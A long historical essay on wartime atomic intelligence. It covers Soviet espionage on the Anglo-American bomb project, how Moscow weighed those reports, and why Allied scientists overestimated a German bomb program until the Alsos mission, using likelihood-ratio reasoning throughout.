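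Physicists could have provided another check on the London papers. In an unpublished 1941 paper, Zeldovich and Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, very close to the British figure of 11. If someone had shown them the London papers, they would have seen at once that the work was serious. The agreement was not quite independent evidence, since both calculations drew on the same published paper by Peierls. But it would have counted against Beria's theory, because forgers who wanted to waste Soviet money would probably not have supplied the right physics.

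The officials who consulted scientists in 1942 did not show them the intelligence. This had the advantage that the scientists could not simply repeat the spies' reports, but they also could not judge whether the British papers were genuine.

By the autumn of 1942 more reports had come in. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, recount that Fitin's service analyzed foreign uranium research and that Beria used the analysis to brief Stalin. Reports of German work on a bomb also reached Stalin by a different route. These may have worried him more than the British papers did, because he was at war with Germany.

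### A laboratory instead of a crash program

Ioffe drafted the order of 28 September 1942, which set a deadline of 1 April 1943 for a feasibility report. The first steps were small. According to the text in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Fritz Lange, a physicist at the Ukrainian academy, had to finish designing a laboratory centrifuge for separating uranium by 20 October, and a factory in Kazan that made lifting machinery had to build it by the new year.

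Kurchatov first saw the London papers in October or November, about a year after they reached Moscow. Holloway writes that Kurchatov concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought and that very good physicists had written the report. On 27 November he sent his analysis to Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister then in charge of the project, and proposed a special committee under Molotov to run the work. Stalin did not create a special committee until August 1945.

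On 28 November, the day after Kurchatov's report, Moscow ordered its London station to get more material on uranium. In the cable, which appears in Vassiliev's notes, Moscow explained that the leadership intended to make a decision "of national importance" and asked about the past year's experiments, military uses and the construction of a plant. The timing suggests that Kurchatov's report prompted the cable. Judging by the wording, Soviet leaders still regarded the main decision as open two months after the September order.

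The project missed its first deadline for a report, 1 April 1943. In February the war cabinet had appointed Kurchatov scientific leader and given him until 5 July to report on whether a bomb was possible. The Academy formally founded his laboratory on 12 April. He started with a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. At the end of July he told Molotov that the country needed to accumulate 100 tons of uranium in 1944 and 1945, but the war cabinet planned for half a ton of uranium metal in 1944.

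The intelligence service was unhappy about this too. In August 1943 Fitin complained to his superior that the laboratory was still getting organized and that its pace was "entirely unsatisfactory". He also said that the government had established the laboratory at his service's request. He had a reason to claim that credit, but he had nothing to gain by saying that the laboratory was failing to use his agents' material.

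Kurchatov made much the same complaint in a letter to Beria on 29 September 1944. He had spent a month studying some 3,000 pages of new intelligence, which he said showed that foreign governments had concentrated scientists and engineers on uranium on a scale unprecedented in the history of science. He called the Soviet position "completely unsatisfactory", with raw materials and uranium separation in the worst state. Many of the organizations that were supposed to help were making no progress, he wrote, because nobody was in overall charge and they underestimated the problem. His laboratory had about 100 people that year, including support staff.

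Three days later Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, wrote to Beria about improving the spying (Merkulov 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*; the first name is a cataloguing error). He referred to an instruction Beria had given him on 29 September, the date of Kurchatov's letter. Beria may have responded to Kurchatov's complaint by asking for still more information, although the shared date could be a coincidence. Merkulov mainly proposed cutting all contact between leading American Communists and scientists working on uranium, because such contact had become too dangerous.

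The letter also says that Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of Los Alamos, told Soviet intelligence in 1942 that the American work had begun. That claim deserves little trust. The letter's text comes from a book by the Schecters, and historians had rejected their earlier accusations against Oppenheimer. Vassiliev's notes also contain evidence against the claim. In January 1943 Moscow told its San Francisco station that recruiting Oppenheimer did not seem possible. In December 1944, more than two months after Merkulov's letter, Moscow told New York that all it knew about him was that he worked at the camp in New Mexico and was a major authority who oversaw the work there. Moscow would be unlikely to write this about someone who had been helping it for two years.

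Beria took over the project from Molotov in December 1944, and it began to move faster. But in May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet effort then employed about 1,000 people or fewer. By then the London papers had been in Moscow for three and a half years, and Soviet agents were reporting from inside Los Alamos.

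Soviet leaders had several reasons not to copy the American bomb project they knew about. The country was fighting for its survival and had hardly any uranium. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa told Molotov that the bomb was a matter for the future rather than for this war, and Kurchatov doubted that he could finish one in time to use it. Beria's distrust of the spies' reports cannot explain the whole delay, since Moscow still treated the bomb as a minor project long after several agents had confirmed the American effort.

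Stalin therefore already knew about the American program from briefings before Hiroshima. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device around 10 July 1945, and the test took place on 16 July. The agents expected an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of high explosive, whereas the Americans announced 20,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb. Holloway has found no evidence that Soviet intelligence knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan. He thinks the attack surprised Stalin, who now knew that the bomb worked, that it was more destructive than expected and that the Americans were willing to use it. Stalin ordered a crash program two weeks after the attack.

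It is risky to judge what a rival knows from what it does. An American official in 1944 might have assumed that if Moscow knew about the plants at Oak Ridge, it would be building similar ones. The Soviets had no such plants, so he would have wrongly concluded that the Manhattan Project was still secret.

### What Fuchs added

Moscow had learned from Cairncross's papers that Britain wanted a bomb, and Fuchs could explain how the Americans were making one. He moved to the United States with a British team late in 1943, and at his second meeting with Soviet intelligence in New York he handed over 50 pages. He went to Los Alamos in August 1944, and his Soviet contacts lost track of him. In November they learned from his sister that he was in New Mexico, not England.

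Fuchs's most useful information concerned plutonium. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously, as Flerov and Petrzhak had found that uranium nuclei do. In plutonium from a reactor, this happens so often that stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before a gun could bring two pieces together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with only a small explosion. The Americans therefore surrounded a plutonium core with explosives that compressed it from all sides at once, a method called implosion. Soviet physicists had no plutonium samples on which to measure the problem, so all this was new to them. In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied its design.

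Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design, nevertheless had his team check everything because they could not be sure the description was completely reliable. Moscow had reason to worry about innocent mistakes as well as planted ones, since a mistyped number could have ruined a bomb. In July 1944 it complained to New York that whoever was retyping Fuchs's papers seemed barely to know English, because even common words were badly distorted.

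Secrecy made checking harder. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, and many of them assumed another Soviet group was working on the same problems. He gained a great reputation for scientific intuition. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence shortened the Soviet project by about a year, but add that it would have been useless without the physicists' own calculations and proofs.

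Beria was still looking for independent confirmation when the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949. He drove over to the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who had attended the 1946 American bomb tests in the Pacific as one of two invited Soviet observers, and asked whether the explosion looked like what he had seen there.

### German spies in America

Germany is not known to have had anyone like Fuchs inside the American project. Its best-documented informant reported from Switzerland, where he attended lectures at the physicist Paul Scherrer's institute. Heisenberg recalled at Farm Hall that the informant once told him the Americans had just built a new heavy-water plant. The report was probably true, because the Manhattan Project had several such plants, but Wellerstein notes that they were a sideline. The Americans' main reactors used graphite. A German physicist who relied on heavy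 water could easily have concluded from the report that the Americans were taking much the same approach.

Heisenberg also remembered an official asking him in the summer of 1944 about a rumor that the Americans would drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In one version of the story he said this was impossible, and in another that it was absolutely possible. Nobody has traced the rumor's source. If he did dismiss it, German officials, unlike Beria, had asked a leading physicist about what they had heard, but it didn't help them because he was wrong.

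In the questionnaire it sent to its supposed agent in early 1945, Germany also asked whether the Americans put protective coverings on their uranium rods and plates, and what the coverings were made of. An engineer trying to build a reactor would want to know this. In April 1942, nearly three years earlier, Moscow had sent New York a list of questions written by someone who already knew what kind of project to look for. The questions covered the industrial separation of uranium-235, the state of research on bombs, the bomb's casing and how to detonate it.

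Such questions are themselves a sign of what a rival is doing. American officials could infer from the German list that somebody in Germany was still struggling with a reactor, and the Soviet list would have revealed a serious interest in a bomb. The FBI saw the German questions because it controlled the agent, but nobody in Washington is known to have read the Soviet ones at the time.

According to Stan Norris's biography of Groves, *Racing for the Bomb*, Groves learned of the captured German agents, who had come through Portugal, on 21 June 1944. He was at a meeting of the Military Policy Committee, which supervised his project. His decision to have the agents report a small academic effort makes sense under the odds rule. German scientists knew that Americans had been studying fission in 1940, so a report that all work had stopped would have looked false and might have exposed the agents.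 A report of a few professors at work would have fitted what Berlin already believed. Whether the report had any effect is unknown. In their questions of 1945, the Germans did ask in which "laboratories" the Americans were using large quantities of uranium, but they might have asked this even if they had never received the message.

Groves's own security force did much worse against Soviet spies. It opened mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). The Germans sent agents into a hostile country, where the authorities soon arrested them, whereas many of the Soviet Union's best sources already worked on the project and approached Moscow out of conviction. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, offered his help in October 1944 because he thought the Soviet Union should not face blackmail at the peace conference.

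### What an insider can and cannot report

An insider's report is the earliest available sign that leaders have made a decision, and it sometimes comes before anyone has ordered a ton of uranium or broken ground for a factory. Cairncross's papers reached Moscow within weeks of Churchill approving the MAUD recommendations, and more than a year before builders started on the first big plant at Oak Ridge.

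But a decision can go out of date quickly. Britain never built its wartime plants, and the work moved to America, where Soviet intelligence was weaker. Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Three months later the Soviet scientists closest to the intelligence still thought Fermi was in New York, as the writer Thomas Powers pointed out in the 1994 exchange. Even at the end of 1944, most of Moscow's information on the American project came through London. A main source there was Engelbert Broda, an Austrian scientist in Cambridge who could read the reports the Americans sent to their British partners. When a colleague lent him the key to the library that held them, Soviet intelligence copied the key for him.

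Information also got lost inside the Soviet system. A February 1944 plan in Vassiliev's notes mentions "Camp Y" near Santa Fe, which was Los Alamos. According to Powers, a report by Kurchatov shows that in December he still did not know the laboratory existed.

The most valuable volunteers can look like police bait. Hall first tried a Soviet film distributor in New York, whose director sent him to a journalist at a Russian-language newspaper. After Hall described the bomb, the journalist had to decide whether to accept a written report, which the police might find on him minutes later. The journalist's wife pretended to go shopping so that she could check whether anyone was watching the building. He took the report partly because he reasoned that a police agent would have held it back until a Soviet official was there to be caught with it. Moscow could later compare Hall's information with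 that of Fuchs, who worked at the same laboratory but did not depend on the same contacts.

An honest insider may also be wrong about anything outside his own work. In March 1942 Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University, told an acquaintance that he was working on a bomb that could destroy a city, not knowing that the man was a Soviet courier. He was right about the American project, though he exaggerated its progress. He also said that the Germans were far ahead and might be ready to use such a bomb, which was completely false. He had no access to German secrets and was presumably repeating what his colleagues feared. Moscow asked New York what evidence there was of a German lead. In November 1944 a plan that Fitin approved still described the reports on Germany as contradictory. According to one, the Germans had achieved significant results, while according to others the war had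 left them unable to do any serious work.

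## Why the Allies believed in a German crash program

Hiskey's belief that Germany was far ahead was common among American scientists. In the summer of 1942, the leading physicists and chemists on the American project thought Germany was building a bomb as fast as it could and had a head start of six months to three years, as Houghton shows from their letters. In fact, German leaders settled for a laboratory project that June. Much of what the Americans had heard about Germany was true, but they would have heard nearly all of it whether Germany had a crash program or only a few dozen physicists doing research.

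### The evidence in 1942

The German physicist Siegfried Flügge published two articles on nuclear energy in 1939. In June he suggested in *Die Naturwissenschaften*, a leading scientific journal, that fission research could lead to atomic weapons, and in August he published a simpler version in a widely read newspaper. Americans took the articles as a sign of German interest in a bomb. The articles showed that one German physicist was interested, but physicists in New York and Paris were interested by then too. If the German government had already begun a secret program, it would probably have stopped Flügge from writing about the subject in a newspaper, so the articles were slight evidence against a program in 1939. They could not show what the government would decide three years later.

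Peter Debye, a Dutch Nobel laureate, brought better evidence when he reached the United States in January 1940. He had directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin until the Germans forced him out and stopped telling him what went on there. But he had noticed that practically everyone in Germany who knew anything about atomic physics or the separation of isotopes (varieties of an element, such as uranium-235) went in and out of the building. This suggested that the German state was interested in uranium, and German Army Ordnance had indeed taken up the subject in September 1939. However, physicists would have come to the institute for either a research project or the early stages of a crash program. Debye's account was also two and a half years old by June 1942, when the chemist Harold Urey repeated it in a letter to Bush.

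Germany also had plenty of uranium. It had taken the Joachimsthal mine from Czechoslovakia, and in 1940 it overran Belgium, where the mining company Union Minière had shipped thousands of tons of ore from the Congo. Americans assumed that the Germans had captured hundreds or perhaps thousands of tons of this ore. But Germany invaded Belgium for other reasons and would have captured the ore even if nobody in Berlin wanted it, so the capture showed only that a shortage of uranium would not stop a German program. In August 1939, Szilard wrote and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt about atomic bombs, which reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. This was a better sign of intent because it was a deliberate choice, although a government that merely wanted to keep its options open might have made it too.

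Heavy water was the most specific sign. The Germans had captured Norsk Hydro in Norway, the only working heavy-water plant in Europe, and the British learned that they were trying to increase its output. In December 1941 Urey brought back news from British sources that Germany was using heavy hydrogen from Norway to make "heavy paraffin". Arthur Compton, the Chicago physicist who was in effect leading the American bomb work, concluded that the paraffin could only be for slowing neutrons in a reactor. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, nobody could think of any use for heavy water except causing a chain reaction in uranium.

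Compton was right that the Germans wanted a reactor. But an observer who already knew that they were doing reactor research would have learned little from their orders for heavy water about whether they had a crash program. Suppose he thought Germany would be 90 percent likely to order heavy water if it had a crash program, and 75 percent likely if it had only a laboratory project aimed at a reactor. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.2. It would have been more useful to know how much heavy water the Germans were getting and where they sent it.

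Werner Heisenberg's return to Germany worried the Americans for more personal reasons. He spent part of the summer of 1939 visiting old colleagues across the United States, and at almost every stop they urged him to stay. George Pegram, who had first offered him a job at Columbia in 1937, offered again, but Heisenberg refused him and everyone else. Most of his hosts decided he was a nationalist who would do whatever his country needed in the coming war, and they feared this would include building a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who hosted him for a week in Michigan, later wrote that only Heisenberg could be "the brains of a German uranium project".

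Heisenberg's refusal to stay in America made a German bomb somewhat more likely, but his friends learned only about his loyalties from it, not about his government's plans. Most people go home when their country is about to fight a war, whether or not it is planning a new weapon, and Heisenberg left before Army Ordnance had started its uranium project.

The most alarming report was a rumor that the Germans had a chain reaction going. Szilard heard it from John Marshall in September 1941 and passed it on to Compton on 1 June 1942, writing that Marshall had heard it from a friend who had arrived from Switzerland, a son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer. The rumor was false, since nobody achieved a chain reaction until Fermi did in December 1942. Yet on 15 July Compton told James Conant, Bush's deputy, that "apparently reliable information" of a German chain reaction had reached the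 Americans. Houghton quotes no other report of one, so Compton may have meant the same rumor, in which case it had come to seem reliable merely by passing from one scientist to another. However, Compton guessed that the reaction had been running for two or three months, which does not fit a story from the previous September.

Houghton argues that each of these worries was reasonable on its own and that together they produced near-panic. Weak signs can add up when they are independent. Six such signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would multiply the odds by about three. But several of these signs had the same explanation, because German physicists were interested in fission and the army was paying for some of their research. An observer who already knew that could learn little from the visitors to Debye's old institute or the heavy water about whether German leaders had decided on an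 all-out effort.

The Americans' alarm came mostly from their existing beliefs about Germany. Many of the best American scientists had studied there. A member of the Alsos mission told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that they generally considered German science far superior to their own, and so assumed the Germans were ahead. Many also thought a dictatorship would be better than a democracy at forcing a large project through. According to Goudsmit, they imagined the Nazis cutting all corners with "ruthless and matchless efficiency".

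### A German timetable based on the American one

On 22 June 1942 Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans planned to have their own. Two days earlier Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist on the project, had written a memorandum with a schedule for German production of fissile material, based on his knowledge of the American plans. The memorandum was still classified when Houghton wrote in 2013, but other accounts give its general conclusion, that by the summer of 1943 Germany would have enough material for at least one bomb and more likely several.

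Urey set out his reasoning most openly, in a letter to Bush on 26 June. He thought it unsafe to assume that the Germans had been less efficient than the Americans. They had started a year earlier, he reasoned, and the Americans would need two more years to get a separation plant running, so the Germans would have one in a year. His method amounts to a simple formula:

*German date = American date − German head start*

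The American date was a guess, and it was too early. The first American bombs were ready in the summer of 1945, so an equally efficient rival with a year's head start would have had its own in the summer of 1944. The head start was also doubtful. Germans had discovered fission, and Americans who visited Europe in the summer of 1939 had reported an intensive effort in Berlin to separate uranium isotopes. But Walker reckons that the two countries had reached similar results by the summer of 1942, which would make the head start roughly zero.

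A more serious problem was that the formula assumed Germany had decided to build a bomb. It gave a date for a German bomb whether or not a German program existed, so it could not help anyone judge whether there was one. (American analysts later estimated the date of the first Soviet bomb in much the same way and made the opposite mistake.)

The method also made Germany seem more dangerous whenever the American work went well. Much of the news from Germany was a year or more old when the alarm came in mid-1942, and Houghton attributes the timing to results in American laboratories. During the previous winter and spring, physicists at Berkeley had made good progress in separating uranium-235. New calculations showed that a bomb would need less of it than expected, and would explode with the force of about 2,000 tons of high explosive instead of 600. The Americans reasoned that if they could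 build such a weapon, the Germans could too.

That reasoning was partly sound. A government is more likely to start a crash program for a weapon that will work, so evidence that a bomb was feasible should have raised the Allies' estimate of the odds of a German program. But feasibility made a German program more likely only if the Germans had made the same discoveries and drawn the same conclusions. Compton acknowledged this condition with his "if", then added that "we dare not discount their knowledge". This was a good reason to take precautions, but not evidence of what the Germans knew.

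Compton feared that Germany might attack with radioactive material even before it had an atomic bomb. In his letter of 15 July he told Conant that there was a real danger of such an attack within the next few months. He calculated that once a German reactor reached 100,000 kilowatts, it could supply material every day for bombs containing about 100,000 curies of radioactivity each. One of these bombs, exploded inside a factory, would make the building uninhabitable for some months. The next day he ordered one of his physicists to drop other duties and organize a defense. A rumor spread that Hitler would attack Chicago, the center of the reactor work, on Christmas Day, and some scientists sent their families to the country.

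Bush was more candid. On 15 December 1942 he reported to the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff that "almost no real information is available" about German progress and that any date for a German bomb would be speculation. He still guessed that Germany might be six months or a year ahead because of its head start. Scientists had been using much the same figure in June, and six months of intelligence work had given him no better basis for it.

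The warnings of 1942 included dates that could be checked. Christmas passed without an attack, and so did the summer of 1943, by which time Wigner had expected Germany to have material for several bombs. Each missed date was evidence against the fast German program the scientists had imagined, though not against a slower one. But in Houghton's account, American leaders in mid-1943 held roughly the same view of Germany as a year earlier.

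### Bush's search for hidden plants

Bush had also tried to find physical evidence. A plant that separates uranium needs a great deal of electricity, and a large reactor needs cooling water, which it returns warmer. At the end of June 1942 he proposed working out what any plant for making fissile material would require, then using economic data and aerial photographs to find matching sites in Germany that Allied aircraft could bomb. In early July he told General George Strong, the head of Army intelligence, that the idea was "none too promising" but that he felt obliged to try it. By 21 September he had concluded that the search was making no progress.

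His memorandum to Strong explains why. Germany seemed to have ample electricity. It had enlarged many power stations at home and in occupied countries, and was importing considerable power from Belgium. The enlarged stations all stood where fuel or water power was easy to get, and none of the known additions was big enough to suggest a bomb plant. But a plant could have drawn on the existing grid, so the Americans could not find it by looking for large additions to nearby stations.

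The survey's failure to find a plant was only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose the survey gave Bush a 20 percent chance of spotting a real German plant, and a 5 percent chance of mistaking some other factory for one. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing would then be 80 divided by 95, or 0.84. An observer who had put the probability of a plant at 50 percent would lower it only to 46 percent.

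The timing made success even less likely. If Urey was right, the German separation plant would start running in the summer of 1943, so in the summer of 1942 it would still have been a building site using little power. A survey of electricity use a year or two later would have been a better test, particularly if it covered whole regions. A plant the size of Oak Ridge would have used a larger share of Germany's electricity than Oak Ridge used of America's.

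Bush's memorandum also shows how easily an analyst can explain away contrary evidence. German officials had said publicly that the country was short of electricity, which would have made a huge separation plant harder to run. Bush presumed that they were trying to mislead their enemies. He may have been right, since officials do lie in wartime and the economic data suggested otherwise. But American scientists explained away German physics papers the same way. Copies that reached them through neutral countries contained articles on nuclear physics and isotope separation, subjects on which American censors blocked all publication. The Americans concluded that Germany was publishing the papers to make them think it had given up on a bomb.

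Flerov had suspected an American program because papers on fission disappeared. If his reasoning was sound, papers that keep appearing must make a program less likely, though perhaps only slightly, because silence and publication can't both be evidence of one. Publishing real results to deceive an enemy would also give him information he can use.

### Groves's intelligence effort

Until 1943 most of the people looking for a German program were either scientists with no experience of intelligence or intelligence officers who knew no physics. The scientists' boldest idea was to kidnap Heisenberg. In October 1942 Victor Weisskopf and the German-born physicist Hans Bethe learned that he was going to lecture in Zurich that December, and they proposed that Weisskopf go there and do it. Oppenheimer and Bush passed the plan to the military, which turned it down, and Weisskopf later called it "harebrained".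 Nothing in Houghton's account suggests that anyone asked why Germany would let the supposed head of its most secret project travel to a neutral country, when the Americans would hardly have let Oppenheimer do so.

In September 1943 General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, asked Groves to take over all foreign intelligence on atomic matters. Groves gave the daily work to Major Robert Furman, a civil engineer who had worked under him building the Pentagon. Oppenheimer advised Furman to find out where the leading German specialists were and what they were doing, because a program could hardly succeed without them. He also suggested watching German purchases of graphite, beryllium, uranium and heavy water, and testing rivers for radioactivity some miles downstream of any suspicious plant. Furman asked other government agencies to look for factories that took in large amounts of raw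 material but shipped almost nothing, as a bomb plant would.

An office in London worked with the agencies that had sources in occupied Europe. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the office opened in December 1943 under Furman. Horace Calvert, an oil-industry lawyer turned intelligence officer, soon took charge of it. His team questioned refugees and read German newspapers and physics journals until they had recent addresses for most of the scientists they wanted. They used aerial photographs to measure daily changes in the ore piles outside the Joachimsthal mine. Since they knew the general grade of the ore, they could estimate how much uranium the mine was producing. They also listed metal refineries, pump makers, power plants and physics laboratories in Axis territory, and crossed a site off only when they had shown that it was not doing atomic work.

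These methods were much better than copying the American schedule because they could provide evidence against a program as well as for it. If the mine's output had stayed low and the physicists had stayed at their universities, Groves would have had good reason to lower his estimate.

Groves asked Luis Alvarez, an experimental physicist who had joined the project in Chicago in 1943, to find a way to tell whether Germany was running reactors. According to the Department of Energy's *Luis Alvarez and the Manhattan Project*, he designed equipment that aircraft could fly over enemy territory to collect air, which scientists then tested for radioactive gas. They found none. This was useful evidence against large-scale plutonium production, because Germany could fake or suppress a journal article much more easily than the gas from a large reactor. It could not rule out a uranium separation plant,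 which needs no reactor, and a small experimental reactor might have escaped notice.

At about the same time, Groves received apparently strong evidence that Germany did have a crash program. Niels Bohr, who reached the United States in December 1943, told Furman about Heisenberg's visit to him in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Historians still dispute what Heisenberg said and meant. In an unsent letter written after the war, Bohr recalled a firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons under Heisenberg's leadership. Houghton assumes that Furman heard much the same account. Bohr was a first-rate witness who knew Heisenberg well, but the conversation was more than two years old and had taken place before German leaders settled for a laboratory project. Like the British papers that Cairncross sent to Moscow, his report came from close to the source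 but was out of date because of later decisions.

Groves also worried that Germany might have found an easier way to build a bomb. He knew that an enemy might not copy American methods, so he was sensibly wary of relying on the American schedule. But this also led him to imagine programs he could hardly hope to detect. Oppenheimer told Furman that a German scientist might have found a way to separate uranium "in his kitchen sink". Groves thought the Germans might make plutonium quickly by ignoring radiation safety and forcing Jewish prisoners to do the dangerous work. If a bomb plant could be that small or simple, failing to find a huge one would offer little reassurance.

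### Why the British were more skeptical

British scientists started watching Germany in the spring of 1940, more than two years before the Americans, and some of them reached a much calmer view. Rudolf Peierls tells part of the story in the American Institute of Physics' *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*. Early in the war, intelligence officers asked him how to find out what Germany was doing, and he gave them a list of physicists to track, beginning with Heisenberg. The officers found Heisenberg's name odd because he had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record of him leaving Britain. Peierls was horrified and decided to do some intelligence work himself.

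Peierls used a German physics journal that listed the lectures at every German university each semester. The lists were hard to fake, because people at a university would notice if it announced lectures by someone who wasn't there. Practically all the German physicists were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, because so many physicists there had left for war work. One exception in Germany was Heisenberg, who was not lecturing. A student in Leipzig who would normally have thanked him for help with a paper thanked another physicist instead. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was "up to something" and that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program". He gives no date for this conclusion.

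His evidence was better than most of what the Americans had in 1942, because a crash program would probably have changed the lists. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that nearly all German physicists would keep their normal teaching posts during a crash program, and a 60 percent chance without one. The likelihood ratio is one-sixth, so learning that they had kept their posts would lower the observer's estimate of the chance of a crash program from 50 percent to 14 percent. The lists also contradicted a story that Urey had heard in 1940. An American officer attached to the German army in France had met a German officer who was trying to recruit French physicists, supposedly because all the German ones were busy with atomic research.

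German radio traffic reassured Charles Frank, who worked in British scientific intelligence. In the American Institute of Physics' *Charles Frank describes keeping track of nuclear work being done in Germany*, he recalls talking to his contact at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking center, at least once a day and receiving virtually nothing that was clearly nuclear. The British could not read every German code, but they had a rough idea of what the unread traffic was about. Frank thought a large project close to building bombs would probably have shown up. But he recognized that Germany might have banned all radio messages about such a secret project, so he and his colleagues could never swear that there was no bomb program, only say that the available evidence suggested there was none.

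Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, makes the much stronger claim that the British knew by mid-1942 that Germany would not have a bomb. That June, Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist who spied for Britain, heard from physicists in Berlin that the leadership had decided against one, and he sent the news through Norway. That summer, three German physicists visiting the heavy-water plant told the Norwegian resistance the same thing. A senior Norwegian at the plant reported that its heavy water went to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested small-scale experiments.

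Watson also reports that in the middle of 1942 Reginald Jones, the head of British scientific intelligence, noticed new papers on fission in German journals. They described work done in 1940 or 1941, but had reached the journals only between February and April 1942. Jones inferred that Germany had kept the research secret while it was considering a bomb, then released it after deciding that a bomb was impractical. Publication alone proved little, as Hahn's wartime papers show, but a sudden release of old papers suggested that the official attitude had changed.

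If Watson's account is right, the British had several sources that agreed and did not all depend on one another. That is good evidence, but "knew" is too strong. Frank did not think he and his colleagues could prove the point, and British intelligence went on organizing attacks on the Norwegian plant. Watson also argues that the United States might never have started its own race if Britain had shared its intelligence. This is doubtful, because Rosbaud heard the news between 4 and 10 June 1942 and Roosevelt approved the American plants on 17 June. By Watson's own account, many American intelligence officers suspected that such reports were German disinformation, and even after the United States learned of them at the end of 1943, Groves kept looking for a German bomb.

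The British and Americans had plentiful intelligence about German rockets but almost none about a German bomb, and they drew opposite conclusions from this. According to Watson, the British took it as evidence against a large atomic project, which should have left traces too. The Americans inferred that Germany was guarding its atomic project even more closely than its rockets. The British inference was sounder, but the comparison was imperfect. Germany had to test its rockets in the open air, where people could see them, but it could have hidden a separation plant inside a building that looked like any other factory.

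### Was the fear reasonable?

Preston (2017) attributes the mistake to fragmentary information and fear of the worst case. The fear was reasonable, because a Germany with atomic bombs might have won the war or destroyed London, and nobody in the Allied governments doubted that Hitler would use them. Joshua Rovner, reviewing a later book by Houghton on the same history in *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), writes that a false alarm would have done little harm, while missing a Nazi bomb would have done enormous harm. If a miss would have been a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the Allies were right to take precautions even at a probability of about 1 percent. Even Peierls's evidence could not have lowered the probability that far.

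The false alarm did lead to deaths, though. In November 1942, gliders carrying commandos to attack the Norwegian plant crashed. Most of the men died, and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1944, a Norwegian commando sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany, and 26 of the 53 passengers and crew drowned. The attacks also risked drawing attention to the Allies' interest in heavy water. In April 1943, after a more successful raid on the plant, *The New York Times* reported that heavy water might provide a devastating new weapon. Urey wrote to the science editors of American magazines insisting that it had no military use, and Groves persuaded the newspaper to drop the story.

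The precautions were easy to defend because their drawbacks were still small compared with the harm a German bomb could do. The estimates were harder to defend because American scientists wrote as though a German program certainly existed and only its date was in doubt. They took German publications as a trick and the shortage of intelligence as a sign of good security. If they had listed in 1942 the signs they would expect from a project still confined to the laboratory, they might have included physicists at their usual posts and heavy water going to research institutes, both of which the British found.

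Rovner suggests that the way Groves organized the search may have made this worse. His intelligence unit existed because Germany might be building a bomb, and its members may have found it hard to conclude that Germany was not. Organizations with broader duties, such as the British codebreakers, had less at stake in the answer. Rovner also says that Groves and other senior officials repeatedly played down evidence against a significant German program. He finds this understandable given the stakes, but warns that false alarms can do harm, citing the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Timothy McDonnell, another reviewer, points out that the Americans became confident there was no German bomb only after the invasion of Europe gave them access to German scientists and laboratories.

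## What Alsos and Farm Hall revealed

The Americans settled the question of a German bomb by sending scientists to Europe behind the advancing Allied armies. The Army proposed the mission, code-named Alsos, in September 1943 to question scientists and seize papers before retreating Germans or looting soldiers could destroy them. To hide their interest in uranium, the mission's members asked about every kind of military research. Of the four scientists on the first expedition, to Italy, only James Fisk of Bell Laboratories knew its real purpose.

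### From Naples to Strasbourg

The mission spent the winter of 1943–44 in southern Italy and collected only hearsay, as Houghton recounts. A physicist in Naples had heard from a colleague in Rome that the Germans had tried to make a nuclear explosive and failed. An exiled Belgian physicist in Algiers did not think they were working on a bomb. Fisk warned that all these reports were suspect. The Belgian already believed that atomic weapons were impossible, and a second professor in Algiers was probably repeating him. The reports were broadly correct, but Fisk was right not to rely on them.

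After Rome fell in June 1944, Moe Berg of the OSS, the American wartime intelligence service, went there to interview the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), both suspected that a German bomb would take at least a decade, but neither had worked on the subject for the Germans. Wick had a letter from Heisenberg, written that January, which mentioned that Heisenberg's laboratory had moved to a "woody region" in southern Germany. The letter helped Alsos find Heisenberg, but Alsos could learn nothing about a bomb from the move, because Allied air raids gave any laboratory in Berlin a reason to leave.

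By then Alsos had a new scientific chief, Samuel Goudsmit, who had hosted Heisenberg in Michigan in 1939. He knew many European physicists personally, and because he had not been told about the Manhattan Project's progress, he could not reveal it if the Germans caught him.

After the mission entered Paris on 25 August 1944, Frédéric Joliot said that the Germans had made little progress. Goudsmit thought Joliot had no idea what was going on in Germany, but Joliot could name the German physicists who had come to use his cyclotron, a particle accelerator used in nuclear experiments. Groves took their visits as proof that a German program existed. The visits did prove that Germany was doing nuclear research, but they could also have suggested that the research was small, since a government with a crash program would probably have built its own machines by 1944. Alsos later learned that Germany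 had one working cyclotron, while the United States had about twenty.

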